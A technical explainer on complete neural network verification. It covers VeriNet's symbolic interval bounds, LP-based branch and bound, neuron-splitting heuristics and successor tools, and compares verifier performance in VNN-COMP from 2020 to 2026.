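For a local robustness query with correct class c, each round has four steps:

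1. ESIP computes a linear formula and a row of errors for every output.
2. For each rival class t, an LP solver looks for an input at which the upper bound on t's score minus c's score is zero or more. If no rival has such an input, the case is safe.
3. Otherwise, VeriNet runs the real network on each input that the solver returned. If the input is a spurious counterexample, VeriNet starts a gradient search from it. A real counterexample ends the whole run with the answer "unsafe".
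4. If the search fails, VeriNet picks one hidden neuron and splits the case in two. For a ReLU, the neuron's input must be at most 0 in one case and at least 0 in the other. Both cases, which the literature calls branches, return to step 1.

The query is safe once every branch is safe. If time runs out first, it stays undecided.

VeriNet avoids repeating work between rounds. A split changes only the formulas in later layers, so ESIP recomputes only those. Once the solver rules out a rival class in one branch, that class stays ruled out in every branch below it, because those branches contain only some of the same inputs.

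### Why the LP needs no hidden neurons

VeriNet's LP has only the network's inputs as variables, because ESIP already expresses the outputs in terms of them. The constraints are the input box, one inequality for the rival class and one for each split. An LP that describes the whole network would also need a variable for every hidden neuron and several constraints for every unstable ReLU. The largest network in the 2020 experiments had 56,384 ReLUs, but its LP had only 3,072 variables, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image.

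ESIP's disadvantage is a looser relaxation, because it encloses each unstable ReLU between parallel lines, while an LP for the whole network can use the smaller triangle.

Before the first split, the solver provides no more information about safety than the concrete bounds do, because some input in a plain box satisfies the inequality exactly when the formula's largest value over that box is zero or more. The solver becomes useful after a split, when its solution must also satisfy the split constraints.

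*DEEPSPLIT* extends the LP to conditions that contain "or". For example, the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" must not score lowest has four alternatives, and a counterexample must violate all of them. The solver therefore looks for one input that satisfies the four inequalities that express these violations. Checking them together can rule out counterexamples that four separate bounds cannot.

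### Searching from a spurious counterexample

Each step of the gradient search changes the input in a direction that should reduce f(x)_c − f(x)_t, the correct class's lead over rival t. VeriNet then moves any value that has left the box back to the nearest limit and checks whether the network now misclassifies the input. The search stops after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the lead has almost stopped changing.

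The search runs on the real network, so an "unsafe" answer always comes with an input that VeriNet has checked.

In the 2020 experiments on three fully connected digit classifiers, 453 queries were unsafe. VeriNet found each counterexample in under a second and had to split in only one of these queries, so the quality of the splitting hardly mattered for most of them.

### A proof with two splits

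Take the earlier network with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂).

Suppose the condition is y ≤ 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2, so the query is safe, but ESIP's upper bound, x₁ + 2, reaches 3. The LP solver can therefore return a candidate such as (1, 0). The real network gives y = 2 there, so the candidate is spurious.

The gradient search can't improve on it. Raising x₁ would raise y, but x₁ is already at its limit. Changing x₂ raises one ReLU and lowers the other by the same amount.

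VeriNet now splits a neuron. Both neurons contribute an error of 1 to the output, so either would do. Suppose it picks h₁:

- If h₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, so y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This branch is safe.
- If h₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂, so y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. This bound still reaches 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. That input satisfies the split constraint, so the LP can't exclude it. The network's true output there is 2, and the search fails again.

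In the second branch, VeriNet splits h₂:

- If h₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- If h₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

This completes the proof with three final branches. The branch with h₁ ≤ 0 covers two of the four patterns of neuron states because its bound was already tight enough.

### Why enough splits settle every ReLU query

Splitting a ReLU at 0 makes it linear in both branches, so its error disappears. Once VeriNet has split every unstable neuron on a path, the formulas for the outputs and the split constraints are exact. The LP then describes the real network for one pattern of neuron states. If the solver finds an input, it is a real counterexample; otherwise, the branch is safe. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N such branches, so the procedure always ends given enough time. In practice, rounding can leave a query open after all the splits, and VeriNet then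 reports "underflow".

This argument needs the LP. In the network above, take the condition y ≥ −0.1. When both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, and the minimum of this formula over the box is −2. There is nothing left to split, yet the bound does not prove the condition. But the two split constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which add up to 2x₁ ≥ 0. The LP solver uses them and finds that no counterexample exists. (Plain interval arithmetic also proves this particular condition, but it cannot replace the LP in general.)

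Xu and colleagues proved that splitting with linear bound propagation alone is incomplete, because bound propagation ignores the constraints that splits place on the inputs and so can't recognise a branch whose constraints contradict each other. They also proved that the method becomes complete if an LP detects every such branch once no splits remain.

The argument doesn't extend to sigmoid and tanh. They stay curved after every split, so no fixed number of branches is guaranteed to be enough.

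### Choosing a neuron from the error matrix

Checking all 2^N branches is infeasible for all but tiny networks, so the running time depends on which neurons the verifier splits. *Learning to Split* gives a small example in which splitting one neuron creates two branches, one of which immediately contradicts the condition. Splitting another neuron only determines which of two inputs is larger, so both branches need more splits.

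Neurify worked through the layers in order and moved on only after it had split every neuron in a layer. VeriNet instead gives each neuron h an impact score, which it reads from the output rows of the error matrix E:

s(h) = |T| · |min(E_c,h, 0)| + Σ max(E_t,h, 0)

Here T is the set of rival classes that the separate concrete bounds have not ruled out, and the sum runs over T. The first term measures how far the neuron's error lowers the correct class's lower bound. Its weight is |T|, the number of remaining rivals, because raising this bound helps against all of them. The second term measures how far the error raises the rivals' upper bounds.

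Suppose three rival classes remain. Neuron 1 has an error of −0.2 at the correct class and no effect on the rivals. Neuron 2 has an error of 0.5 at one rival and no effect elsewhere. Neuron 1 scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and neuron 2 scores 0.5, so VeriNet splits neuron 1.

### Direct and indirect effects

In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio distinguish three effects of splitting a neuron. The direct effect is that the neuron's error disappears from the output. The indirect effect is that later neurons get tighter bounds, which brings their lines closer together and reduces their errors. The propagation effect is that the formula now passes through the ReLU itself instead of the sloping lower line.

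The direct score equals the 2020 impact score for classifiers, but also covers other output conditions. The indirect score depends on how strongly the neuron h affects each later neuron k. Let E_k,h be the error that h passes to the input of k, and let l_k and u_k be the concrete bounds on that input. Then

α(h, k) = E_k,h / u_k if E_k,h ≥ 0, and E_k,h / l_k otherwise.

This estimates what fraction of k's error a split of h would remove. If E_k,h is positive, the split should lower u_k by about that amount, and k would become inactive if u_k fell all the way to 0. If E_k,h is negative, the split should raise l_k towards 0 instead. The full score is

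s(h) = s_dir(h) + Σ α(h, k) s(k),

where the sum, the indirect score, runs over all neurons k in later hidden layers. Neurons in the last hidden layer have only a direct score, so the program starts there and works backwards.

Henriksen's three-neuron network shows the difference. It computes a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(a), c = ReLU(−a) and y = b + c, with x in [−1, 1]. For an upper limit on y, the direct scores are the output errors, which are 1/6 for a and 1/3 each for b and c. With the 2020 score, VeriNet would therefore choose b or c.

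The input of b has an upper bound of 1 and an error of 1/2 from a, so α(a, b) = 1/2. The input of c has a lower bound of −1 and an error of −1/2 from a, so α(a, c) is also 1/2. The new score of a is

1/6 + ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 1/3 = 1/2,

so DEEPSPLIT chooses a. In the branch where a is inactive, its output is 0, and b and c become stable without any further split. (The upper bound on y is already exact here, so the example only shows how the score ranks the neurons.)

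DEEPSPLIT can also split an input range in half. Inputs have no error, so DEEPSPLIT scores them only indirectly, by how much halving the range would narrow the bounds on later neurons. The program considers these splits only down to a fixed depth, because with unlimited input splits it might never split all the ReLUs.

The score leaves out the propagation effect because it appeared to matter little in experiments on ReLU networks, but it can matter in particular cases. In the earlier example with h₁ and h₂, where x₁ and x₂ are in [−1, 1], if the rival class scores ReLU(h₁) and the correct class scores ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) + 0.5, the direct score is 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂, so the program splits h₁ first. But ReLU(h₁) cancels in the difference between the two class scores, so splitting h₁ achieves nothing. The bound is loose because the sloping lower line at h₂ can fall below zero, and splitting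 h₂ alone would have proved the query.

### Keeping the errors as LP variables

The 2020 version handles split constraints in a wasteful way. A hidden neuron's input is a formula in the network's inputs plus errors from earlier neurons, and the LP had no variables for these errors. For the inactive branch, VeriNet therefore required only that the input's lower symbolic bound be at most 0. For the active branch, it required only that the upper symbolic bound be at least 0. Both constraints are sound, but they let through many inputs that don't belong to the branch. (*DEEPSPLIT* prints the upper bound in the inactive branch as well, which must be a misprint, because that constraint could exclude real counterexamples.)

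DEEPSPLIT gives the LP a variable t between 0 and 1 for each error. The output formula and all the split constraints share these variables, so each error must have the same value in all of them.

In the three-neuron network, take the condition y ≥ −0.1 and the branch where b is active. ESIP gives

input of b = (x + t_a)/2 and y = (x + t_a + t_c)/3.

With the older encoding, the constraint is (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0, which holds for every x in the box. The solver can set x = −1 and both t's to 0, which gives y = −1/3, a spurious counterexample. With the new encoding, the constraint is (x + t_a)/2 ≥ 0. The same sum appears in y, so y can't be negative, and the branch is safe.

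The LP now has more variables, but it still needs no separate constraints to describe each ReLU. Backward substitution tightens ESIP's bounds at hidden neurons and also gives the LP a second inequality. A candidate has to satisfy both this inequality and the one from ESIP, so the solver can exclude inputs that either one alone would allow. To save time on easy queries, DEEPSPLIT runs only ESIP in the first round and adds backward substitution after the first split.

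### What each improvement contributed

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the three changes on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, removing the changes one at a time.

| Version | Queries settled | Time (seconds) | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DEEPSPLIT | 75 | 31.6 | 8,643 |
| Without the indirect score | 75 | 429.9 | 174,040 |
| Without backward substitution | 72 | 5,568.3 | 1,470,569 |
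| With the older LP encoding | 75 | 184.7 | 82,966 |

The indirect score reduced the number of branches by a factor of 20 and the time by a factor of almost 14. The new LP encoding made the program about six times faster.

Backward substitution had the largest effect, but its size is less certain. Each query had a limit of 1,800 seconds, so three timeouts would take 5,400 seconds. If the reported time includes the timeouts, they account for nearly all of it.

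The branch counts are probably totals, although the paper describes them as means per query. The times must be totals, since one of them exceeds the limit for a single query. If the counts were means, the full version would have processed about 20,000 branches per second on a 12-core processor, which seems unlikely. The ratios are the same either way, but they may differ for other networks because the experiment covers only one small network.

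### Putting the splits into the bounds

LP solvers are hard to run on graphics processors, which can bound hundreds of branches at once, so in 2020 Xu and colleagues tried to use the LP as little as possible. Their program bounded batches of 200 to 400 branches with α-CROWN and called the LP solver only when more than 12,000 branches were open. If the LP closed a branch, the program also checked the parent, since closing the parent removes all the branches below it.

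β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN* with several colleagues, includes the split constraints in the bound itself. The condition y ≥ −0.1 on the network with h₁ and h₂ shows how. When both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, and neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can be negative. Subtracting non-negative multiples of them can therefore only lower y:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

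With β₁ = β₂ = 0, the bound is −2, as before. Setting β₁ = β₂ = 1 cancels all the terms and raises the bound to 0, which closes the branch without an LP.

The program starts from any non-negative β's and adjusts them by gradient steps, as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines. The bound is sound at every step. The name α,β-CROWN refers to these two sets of parameters. According to the paper, β-CROWN with branch and bound was up to 1,000 times faster than LP-based branch and bound, and its bounds were generally tighter than those of typical LP verifiers because it can optimise the bounds on hidden neurons at the same time.

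### Learning from contradictions

VeriNet passes some results from a branch to its sub-branches, but does not reuse results in other parts of the search. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, which shares such information across the whole search. NeuralSAT adapts the standard algorithm of SMT solvers, using a true-or-false variable for each neuron to record whether it is active.

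*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes NeuralSAT's cycle. NeuralSAT chooses a state for one neuron and infers which other states follow. It then uses LP solving and bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it identifies the choices that caused the conflict, stores a rule that forbids this combination, and backtracks.

For example, suppose x₁ lies in [0.5, 1] in the network with h₁ and h₂. Then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≥ 1, so the two neurons can't both be inactive. Once the solver finds this, it can store the rule "h₁ is active or h₂ is active". In a larger network, this rule would exclude every later branch that makes both neurons inactive, whatever the states of the other neurons. BICCOS, described earlier, turns the same kind of information into a cutting plane.

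### Changing the order of the branches

Several recent methods keep DEEPSPLIT's choice of neuron but change which branch the verifier examines next. A simple verifier examines branches in the order it created them. A better order can reach a counterexample much sooner if the query is unsafe, but should make little difference if the query is safe, because every branch has to be closed anyway.

Oliva, which Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, ranks each open branch by

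½ · (number of splits / number of neurons) + ½ · (p / p_min).

Here p is the lower bound on the quantity that the condition requires to be positive. It is negative in an open branch and is scaled using p_min. The first term favours branches with many splits, because a violation that remains under less relaxation is more likely to be real. This term is often small. After 30 splits in a network with 3,172 neurons, it contributes about 0.005, so the order depends mostly on how far the relaxed network violates the condition.

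One version of Oliva always follows the more promising branch. Another sometimes chooses at random, especially early on, in case the ranking is misleading.

The experiments covered 690 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The baseline used the same bounds and the same choice of neuron, so the comparison isolates the order of the branches:

| Network | Queries | Settled by the baseline | Settled by greedy Oliva |
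|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 hidden layers | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 78 | 65 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 |

The largest speed-up was about 80 times, but the median was 2.2 times. The gains came mainly from unsafe queries. They might be smaller in VeriNet because it already runs a gradient search from each spurious counterexample. The baseline, as described, only checks the candidate itself.

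*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABONN, an earlier method that uses almost the same ranking but adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. ABONN settled 106 of 115 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 27 for its baseline. On the two digit classifiers, it settled slightly fewer than the baseline.

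### Scoring neurons at the spurious counterexample

α,β-CROWN usually spends more effort on choosing a neuron than VeriNet does. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes its best rule, FSB, as a short trial. FSB first selects promising neurons with BaBSR, a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. It then simulates a split of each candidate and compares the results.

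DRG-BaB avoids the trial by examining the spurious counterexample. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) read this input from the signs of the coefficients in the final bound formula, without an LP solver. They then score each unstable ReLU by multiplying the gap between the ReLU and its upper line at that input by the neuron's effect on the bound. The gap counts only where the bound uses the upper line. α-CROWN can adjust the lower line by changing its slope, but only a split or tighter concrete bounds can improve the upper one.

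In their example, two neurons have equal effects on the output. Neuron A's input ranges over [−2, 18] and neuron B's over [−4, 4], so a rule based on width would split A. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8, so its actual output is 8 and its upper line is at 9, a gap of 1. B's input and actual output are both 0 and its upper line is at 2, a gap of 2. Splitting B therefore removes more of the error. VeriNet's ESIP errors, 1.8 for A and 2 for B, would also favor splitting B, but more narrowly.

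The table gives the mean number of branches on three CIFAR-10 networks, with the mean time in seconds in parentheses.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (9.8) | 8 (7.1) | 6 (10.3) |
| Wide | 33,533 (25.2) | 52,884 (30.9) | 19,768 (19.6) |
| Base | 63,474 (40.7) | 48,757 (29.4) | 34,936 (26.1) |

A few hard queries dominate these means. On the Deep network, the median is one branch for BaBSR and none for DRG-BaB, so most queries needed little or no splitting. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB has a slightly lower median than BaBSR but a much higher mean. FSB needs the fewest branches everywhere, although its trials made it the slowest of the three on the Deep network.

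DRG-BaB, which ignores the lower lines, needed an average of 578 branches on the Base network. A version that also counted the lower lines' gaps needed an average of 43,855 on the same queries.

### Cutting the input box at an angle

ReluVal bisects one input range at a time, so all its cuts are parallel to the axes. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show how this can fail on a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y in [0, 1]:

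ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

Suppose the condition is that the output never exceeds 1. Axis-parallel cuts always leave a small box that contains the corner x = y = 1. If this box is a square with sides of length d, then y − x ranges from −d to d, and the upper line gives

output ≤ x + (y − x + d)/2 ≤ 1 + d/2.

This is above 1 however small the square becomes, so bisection never finishes.

A single cut along the line x = y solves the problem, because the output is x on one side and y on the other. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, finds such cuts by making one of an unstable neuron's symbolic bounds a new input coordinate. It uses an LP solver to compute the ranges of the new coordinates, then repeats the symbolic propagation with them. VeriNet also adds a neuron's split constraint to its LP, but its symbolic propagation still covers the whole input box, whereas DCut also uses the cut to tighten the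 bounds on other hidden neurons.

DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal on 93.5% of the ACAS Xu queries. On one query, it proved the condition with 64 final subproblems where ReluVal needed 33,000. But it was faster on only 11.6% of the queries, because its LP calls take longer than ReluVal's simple bisections. DCut also uses Neurify's sloping lines. If the version of ReluVal in the comparison didn't, part of the reduction in subproblems may come from tighter bounds.

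## How has VeriNet performed against other verifiers?

VeriNet settled queries faster than the other complete verifiers that its developers tested in 2020, and DEEPSPLIT was faster still in 2021. The merged tool came second in VNN-COMP 2021 and third in 2022. It is not among the 13 tools listed for the 2026 competition. Tools that bound many branches at once on graphics processors took the top places that year.

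### The first tests against Neurify

In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify on three fully connected digit classifiers from the Neurify paper, which have 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs. Each pixel could change by up to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15 units on a scale from 0 to 255, and each query had a one-hour time limit. Of the 1,350 queries, 810 were safe, 453 were unsafe, and 81 timed out in both tools. The comparison excludes the other six because Neurify kept running past the limit.

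VeriNet settled each of the 453 unsafe queries in under a second, while Neurify timed out on several. With each timeout counted as an hour, Neurify took 4,068 times as long in total. A few timeouts can produce this ratio because one timeout lasts longer than all the VeriNet runs together. VeriNet rarely had to split on these queries, so almost all of the speedup came from its gradient search.

On safe queries, where the search can't help, VeriNet was about ten times as fast as Neurify on most images that required splitting. The two tools compute the same bounds before the first split, so the choice of which neurons to split probably explains much of this difference, although faster code may also have contributed.

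The next test used a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and 50 images for each limit on the pixel change. Both tools settled everything at 1 and 2 units. At 5 units, VeriNet proved 42 queries safe and Neurify 37. At 10 and 15 units, each tool managed only one proof, but VeriNet found 25 counterexamples and Neurify 16. Neurify ended with an "underflow" on every query it left open. It skips the convolutional layers when it starts splitting, so it isn't complete for this network. (Henriksen and Lomuscio had also found a bug in Neurify that could affect convolutional networks, and they tested a version with their own fix.)

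The largest network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 56,384 ReLUs, seven convolutional layers and an accuracy of 85.56%. Neither Neurify nor Marabou could check it, and Henriksen and Lomuscio knew of no larger network that a complete method had verified. VeriNet's results were:

| Largest pixel change | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
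| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

These limits are much smaller than those for the digits. They appear to use the same 0 to 255 scale, on which ordinary image files store only whole numbers. If so, a box with a limit below 1 contains no image that such a file could store except the original. VeriNet proved no cases safe at a limit of 1, where the box first includes neighbouring images.

### DEEPSPLIT against the CPU tools of 2021

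For the DEEPSPLIT paper, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared the CPU-based tools that had finished in the top three of at least one category in VNN-COMP 2020: VeriNet, nnenum (a reachable-set tool), ERAN (which combines bounds with mixed-integer programming) and Venus (also based on mixed-integer programming). They added Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and excluded OVAL because it relies heavily on graphics processors. All the tools ran on the same 12-core workstation, with a limit of 30 minutes per query.

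On three fully connected digit classifiers, DEEPSPLIT was 90 times as fast as VeriNet and 157 times as fast as nnenum. On four convolutional networks, it was 12.3 times as fast as VeriNet and 7.4 times as fast as nnenum. Marabou was tested only on the fully connected networks, where it was not among the leading tools.

The paper computes these speed-ups by comparing the total time each tool took on its n fastest settled queries, where n is the number settled by the tool that settled fewer. Suppose tool A settles four queries in 1, 1, 2 and 50 seconds, and tool B settles three in 1, 3 and 400 seconds. The totals for the three fastest are 4 and 404 seconds, so A's speed-up is 101, even though both tools took 1 second on their fastest query. The totals exclude timeouts and may cover different queries for each tool.

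The tools were much closer in the number of queries they settled. On the fully connected networks, DEEPSPLIT proved 109 queries safe and found 68 counterexamples. nnenum was second in proofs, with 107, and VeriNet was second in counterexamples, with 66. An older tool could often reach the same verdict if given half an hour.

On the convolutional networks, DEEPSPLIT made 240 proofs and VeriNet made 188, and each found 42 counterexamples. ERAN's complete mode made the most proofs, 251, but found only three counterexamples. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested ERAN without the counterexample search that its developers had added for the 2020 competition. With 29 more counterexamples, ERAN would have settled more queries than DEEPSPLIT, although it was generally among the slowest tools.

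### Second and third place in the competitions

In the first VNN-COMP (2020), the teams tested their own tools. From 2021, the organisers ran all the entries on rented machines of equal cost, about three dollars an hour. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, the others get a proportional score, and the total decides the ranking.

In the 2021 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), VeriNet came second with 701.2 or 705.0 points, depending on how the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time. Bak and colleagues list it as running without a graphics processor that year. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that VeriNet ran on a machine with one in 2022 and came third. MN-BaB, a tool from ETH Zurich that adds multi-neuron relaxations to bound propagation and splitting,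 came second.

| Year | Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | 1 | 779.7 | 589 | 177 |
| 2021 | VeriNet | 2 | 705.0 | 542 | 175 |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,274.9 | 723 | 227 |
| 2022 | MN-BaB | 2 | 1,017.5 | 585 | 227 |
| 2022 | VeriNet | 3 | 892.4 | 526 | 228 |

VeriNet scored 88% of the maximum in 2021 and 69% in 2022, while α,β-CROWN stayed at about 98%. VeriNet's total score still rose, because the 2022 total adds up thirteen benchmark scores and the 2021 total eight.

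VeriNet trailed the winner, α,β-CROWN, almost entirely in proofs. In both 2021 and 2022, the number of counterexamples it found was within two of the winner's. In 2021 it made 47 fewer proofs, and three benchmarks accounted for 32 of these. One was the set of digit classifiers that VeriNet's own team had proposed, where VeriNet made 39 proofs and α,β-CROWN made 49. In 2022 VeriNet made 197 fewer proofs.

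VeriNet could still outscore α,β-CROWN on small networks. On the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2021, both tools settled 185 queries, but VeriNet scored 97.0 points and α,β-CROWN 90.7 because the rules then gave bonuses for speed. The highest score went to nnenum, which, like VeriNet, ran on ordinary processors.

Debona entered only five benchmarks in 2022 and came eighth. By then it ran ESIP first and used backward substitution only if ESIP failed.

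### Why batches of bounds overtook LP calls

VeriNet calls an LP solver in every branch. Each step of the solver depends on the previous one, and the number of steps varies between branches. This makes the work poorly suited to GPUs, which are fast when they can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. VeriNet can run branches in parallel on separate CPU cores, but a typical machine has only a few dozen.

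Bound propagation consists mainly of multiplying by the network's weight matrices. All branches share these matrices and differ only in their neuron states, concrete bounds and slopes. A program can therefore stack the formulas of several hundred branches and multiply them all in one operation. According to OVAL's developers, whose description Bak and colleagues reproduce, the tool runs both the branches and the calculations within each branch in parallel.

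This would help less if the bounds were much looser than an LP's, but β-CROWN includes the split constraints, and α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than an LP with fixed hidden-layer bounds. In 2021, α,β-CROWN's developers said they did not use an LP solver to tighten bounds because of α-CROWN's strength.

They kept mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, where it computed tighter bounds on hidden neurons. They found it useful even though their rented machine had a strong GPU and weak CPUs. ERAN needed both to be strong, and its developers reported that one had slowed the other on the competition machine.

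The competition results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Bak and colleagues noted that tools using graphics processors generally did better in 2021, and Müller and colleagues found that the top three tools in 2022 all combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. VeriNet was one of those three, so a graphics processor alone was not enough to keep up with the other two. Its LP calls may have held it back, but MN-BaB also had tighter relaxations. The benchmarks had become harder too, with residual networks of up to 286,820 ReLUs. The version of VeriNet that competed in 2022 is not public, so outsiders can't measure how much time it spent in the LP solver.

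### The leaders in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the maximum score was 2,400. The table lists the first four places and the ninth, using results from Ladner and colleagues.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
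| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The same three tools led a smaller track with six further benchmarks, scoring 600, 574 and 478 points. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, as in 2025.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of its techniques were already known, including bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, exact reachable sets and mixed-integer programming. The developers describe only one part as possibly new, a solver that handles the splitting on a graphics processor. Vibecheck tied with α,β-CROWN on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and scored lower on nine and higher on two. The traffic-sign benchmark accounts for 39 points of the 65-point gap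 between them.

PyRAT, which came third, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that came sixth, both use zonotopes, which are closely related to VeriNet's ESIP. Both tools can process many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor. Their results suggest that formulas with error terms are still competitive when a program can compute them in batches.

The top eight tools all ran on machines with graphics processors, and the three whose teams chose machines without them came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. However, nearly all the methods in NNV, a reachable-set tool from Vanderbilt University that came fifth, run on ordinary processors.

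No direct comparison shows where VeriNet would have placed in the 2026 competition. It would probably still be close to the top on ACAS Xu, where it settled 185 queries in 2021 and the leaders settled 186 in 2026. One of the 2026 benchmarks, Relusplitter, takes queries from two benchmarks that the VeriNet team proposed and from two others, then rewrites the networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable neurons.

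### What bounds achieve without splitting

SuperSimple, which came ninth, is a deliberately basic verifier by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University. It first runs a gradient attack to look for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN. If these bounds don't prove the condition, it reports "unknown" instead of splitting neurons or inputs.

The attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN found. The bounds produced 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Most of the difference between a simple tool and the best one is therefore in the proofs, as it was for VeriNet in 2022. The share varies greatly between benchmarks:

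| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| CORA image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shifts in digits | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Power grids | 17 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |

Splitting was almost unnecessary on the malware classifiers. One purpose of SuperSimple is to identify such benchmarks, because they no longer distinguish between good verifiers.

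The two zeros arose partly because the α,β-CROWN team, when building those benchmarks, removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust. α-CROWN could still have proved some of the remaining images robust, but SuperSimple had no graphics processor, so it may have run out of time on these large networks. The overall figure of 27% probably understates what bounds alone can do on queries not filtered for difficulty.

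### Reading the scores

Because benchmarks are weighted equally, the points lost per unsettled query vary widely between them. PyRAT lost 3 points for settling 33 fewer queries than the two leaders on the sentence classifiers, while Vibecheck lost 39 for settling 14 fewer than α,β-CROWN on the traffic signs. The total also depends on how many benchmarks a tool enters. Bright came seventh with 1,000.5 points from only 11 benchmarks, an average of 91, while PyRAT averaged 76 over all 24. Bright does not support the more complex networks, so its average comes from an easier set of benchmarks.

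In 2026, verifiers lost 150 points for each wrong answer and earned 10 for each correct one. NeuralSAT settled 963 of the 1,080 queries about sentences, but penalties for wrong answers reduced its score on them to zero.

Some teams tune their tools to the benchmarks. MN-BaB's developers chose its mode by hand for each type of network in 2022, and NNV's developers tailored their approach to each benchmark in 2026. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A highly tuned tool may perform worse on a new network than its ranking suggests. The organisers named less tuning as a goal in both years.

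The entrants also propose many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team contributed seven of the 24 in 2026, which could favour the kinds of network the tool handles well. But at least one other benchmark, a set of 60 queries on image classifiers, works against it. Kaulen chose 18 of those queries because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them within 1,000 seconds.

Machines that cost the same can have different hardware. In 2026, a team could have 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, or a graphics processor plus 8 or 32 virtual cores. This puts a tool that needs plenty of both at a disadvantage, and the tools might rank differently on a user's own machine. Time limits also affect the results. VeriNet's developers allowed an hour per query in 2020, but the sentence classifiers had a limit of 20 seconds in 2026.

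A lower-ranked tool can settle queries that a higher-ranked one misses. On a 2026 benchmark derived from ACAS Xu, PyRAT proved 40 of the 50 queries and found no counterexamples, while Vibecheck proved 34 and found four counterexamples. Together they settled at least 44 queries, though α,β-CROWN settled all 50.

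## Why do large networks remain hard?

A verifier can fail on a large network because computing one set of bounds takes too much memory or time, because the bounds are too loose, or because the query needs too many splits. A network's parameter count is often a poor guide to how severe these problems will be.

### Memory and time for one set of bounds

For every neuron in the current layer, ESIP stores a formula, plus one error for each unstable neuron in earlier layers. If a layer of 8,192 neurons follows 40,000 unstable ones, its error matrix has 8,192 × 40,000 entries, or about 328 million, which take up 1.3 GB at four bytes each. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, the formulas take up only 0.1 GB.

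Each open branch has its own errors, so a program that bounds many branches at once needs one such matrix per branch. Most teams at VNN-COMP 2026 chose a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, which could hold 18 of these matrices if it held nothing else. A batch of 200 branches would need about 260 GB. If only a tenth of the earlier neurons were unstable, each matrix would shrink to 0.13 GB and about 180 would fit.

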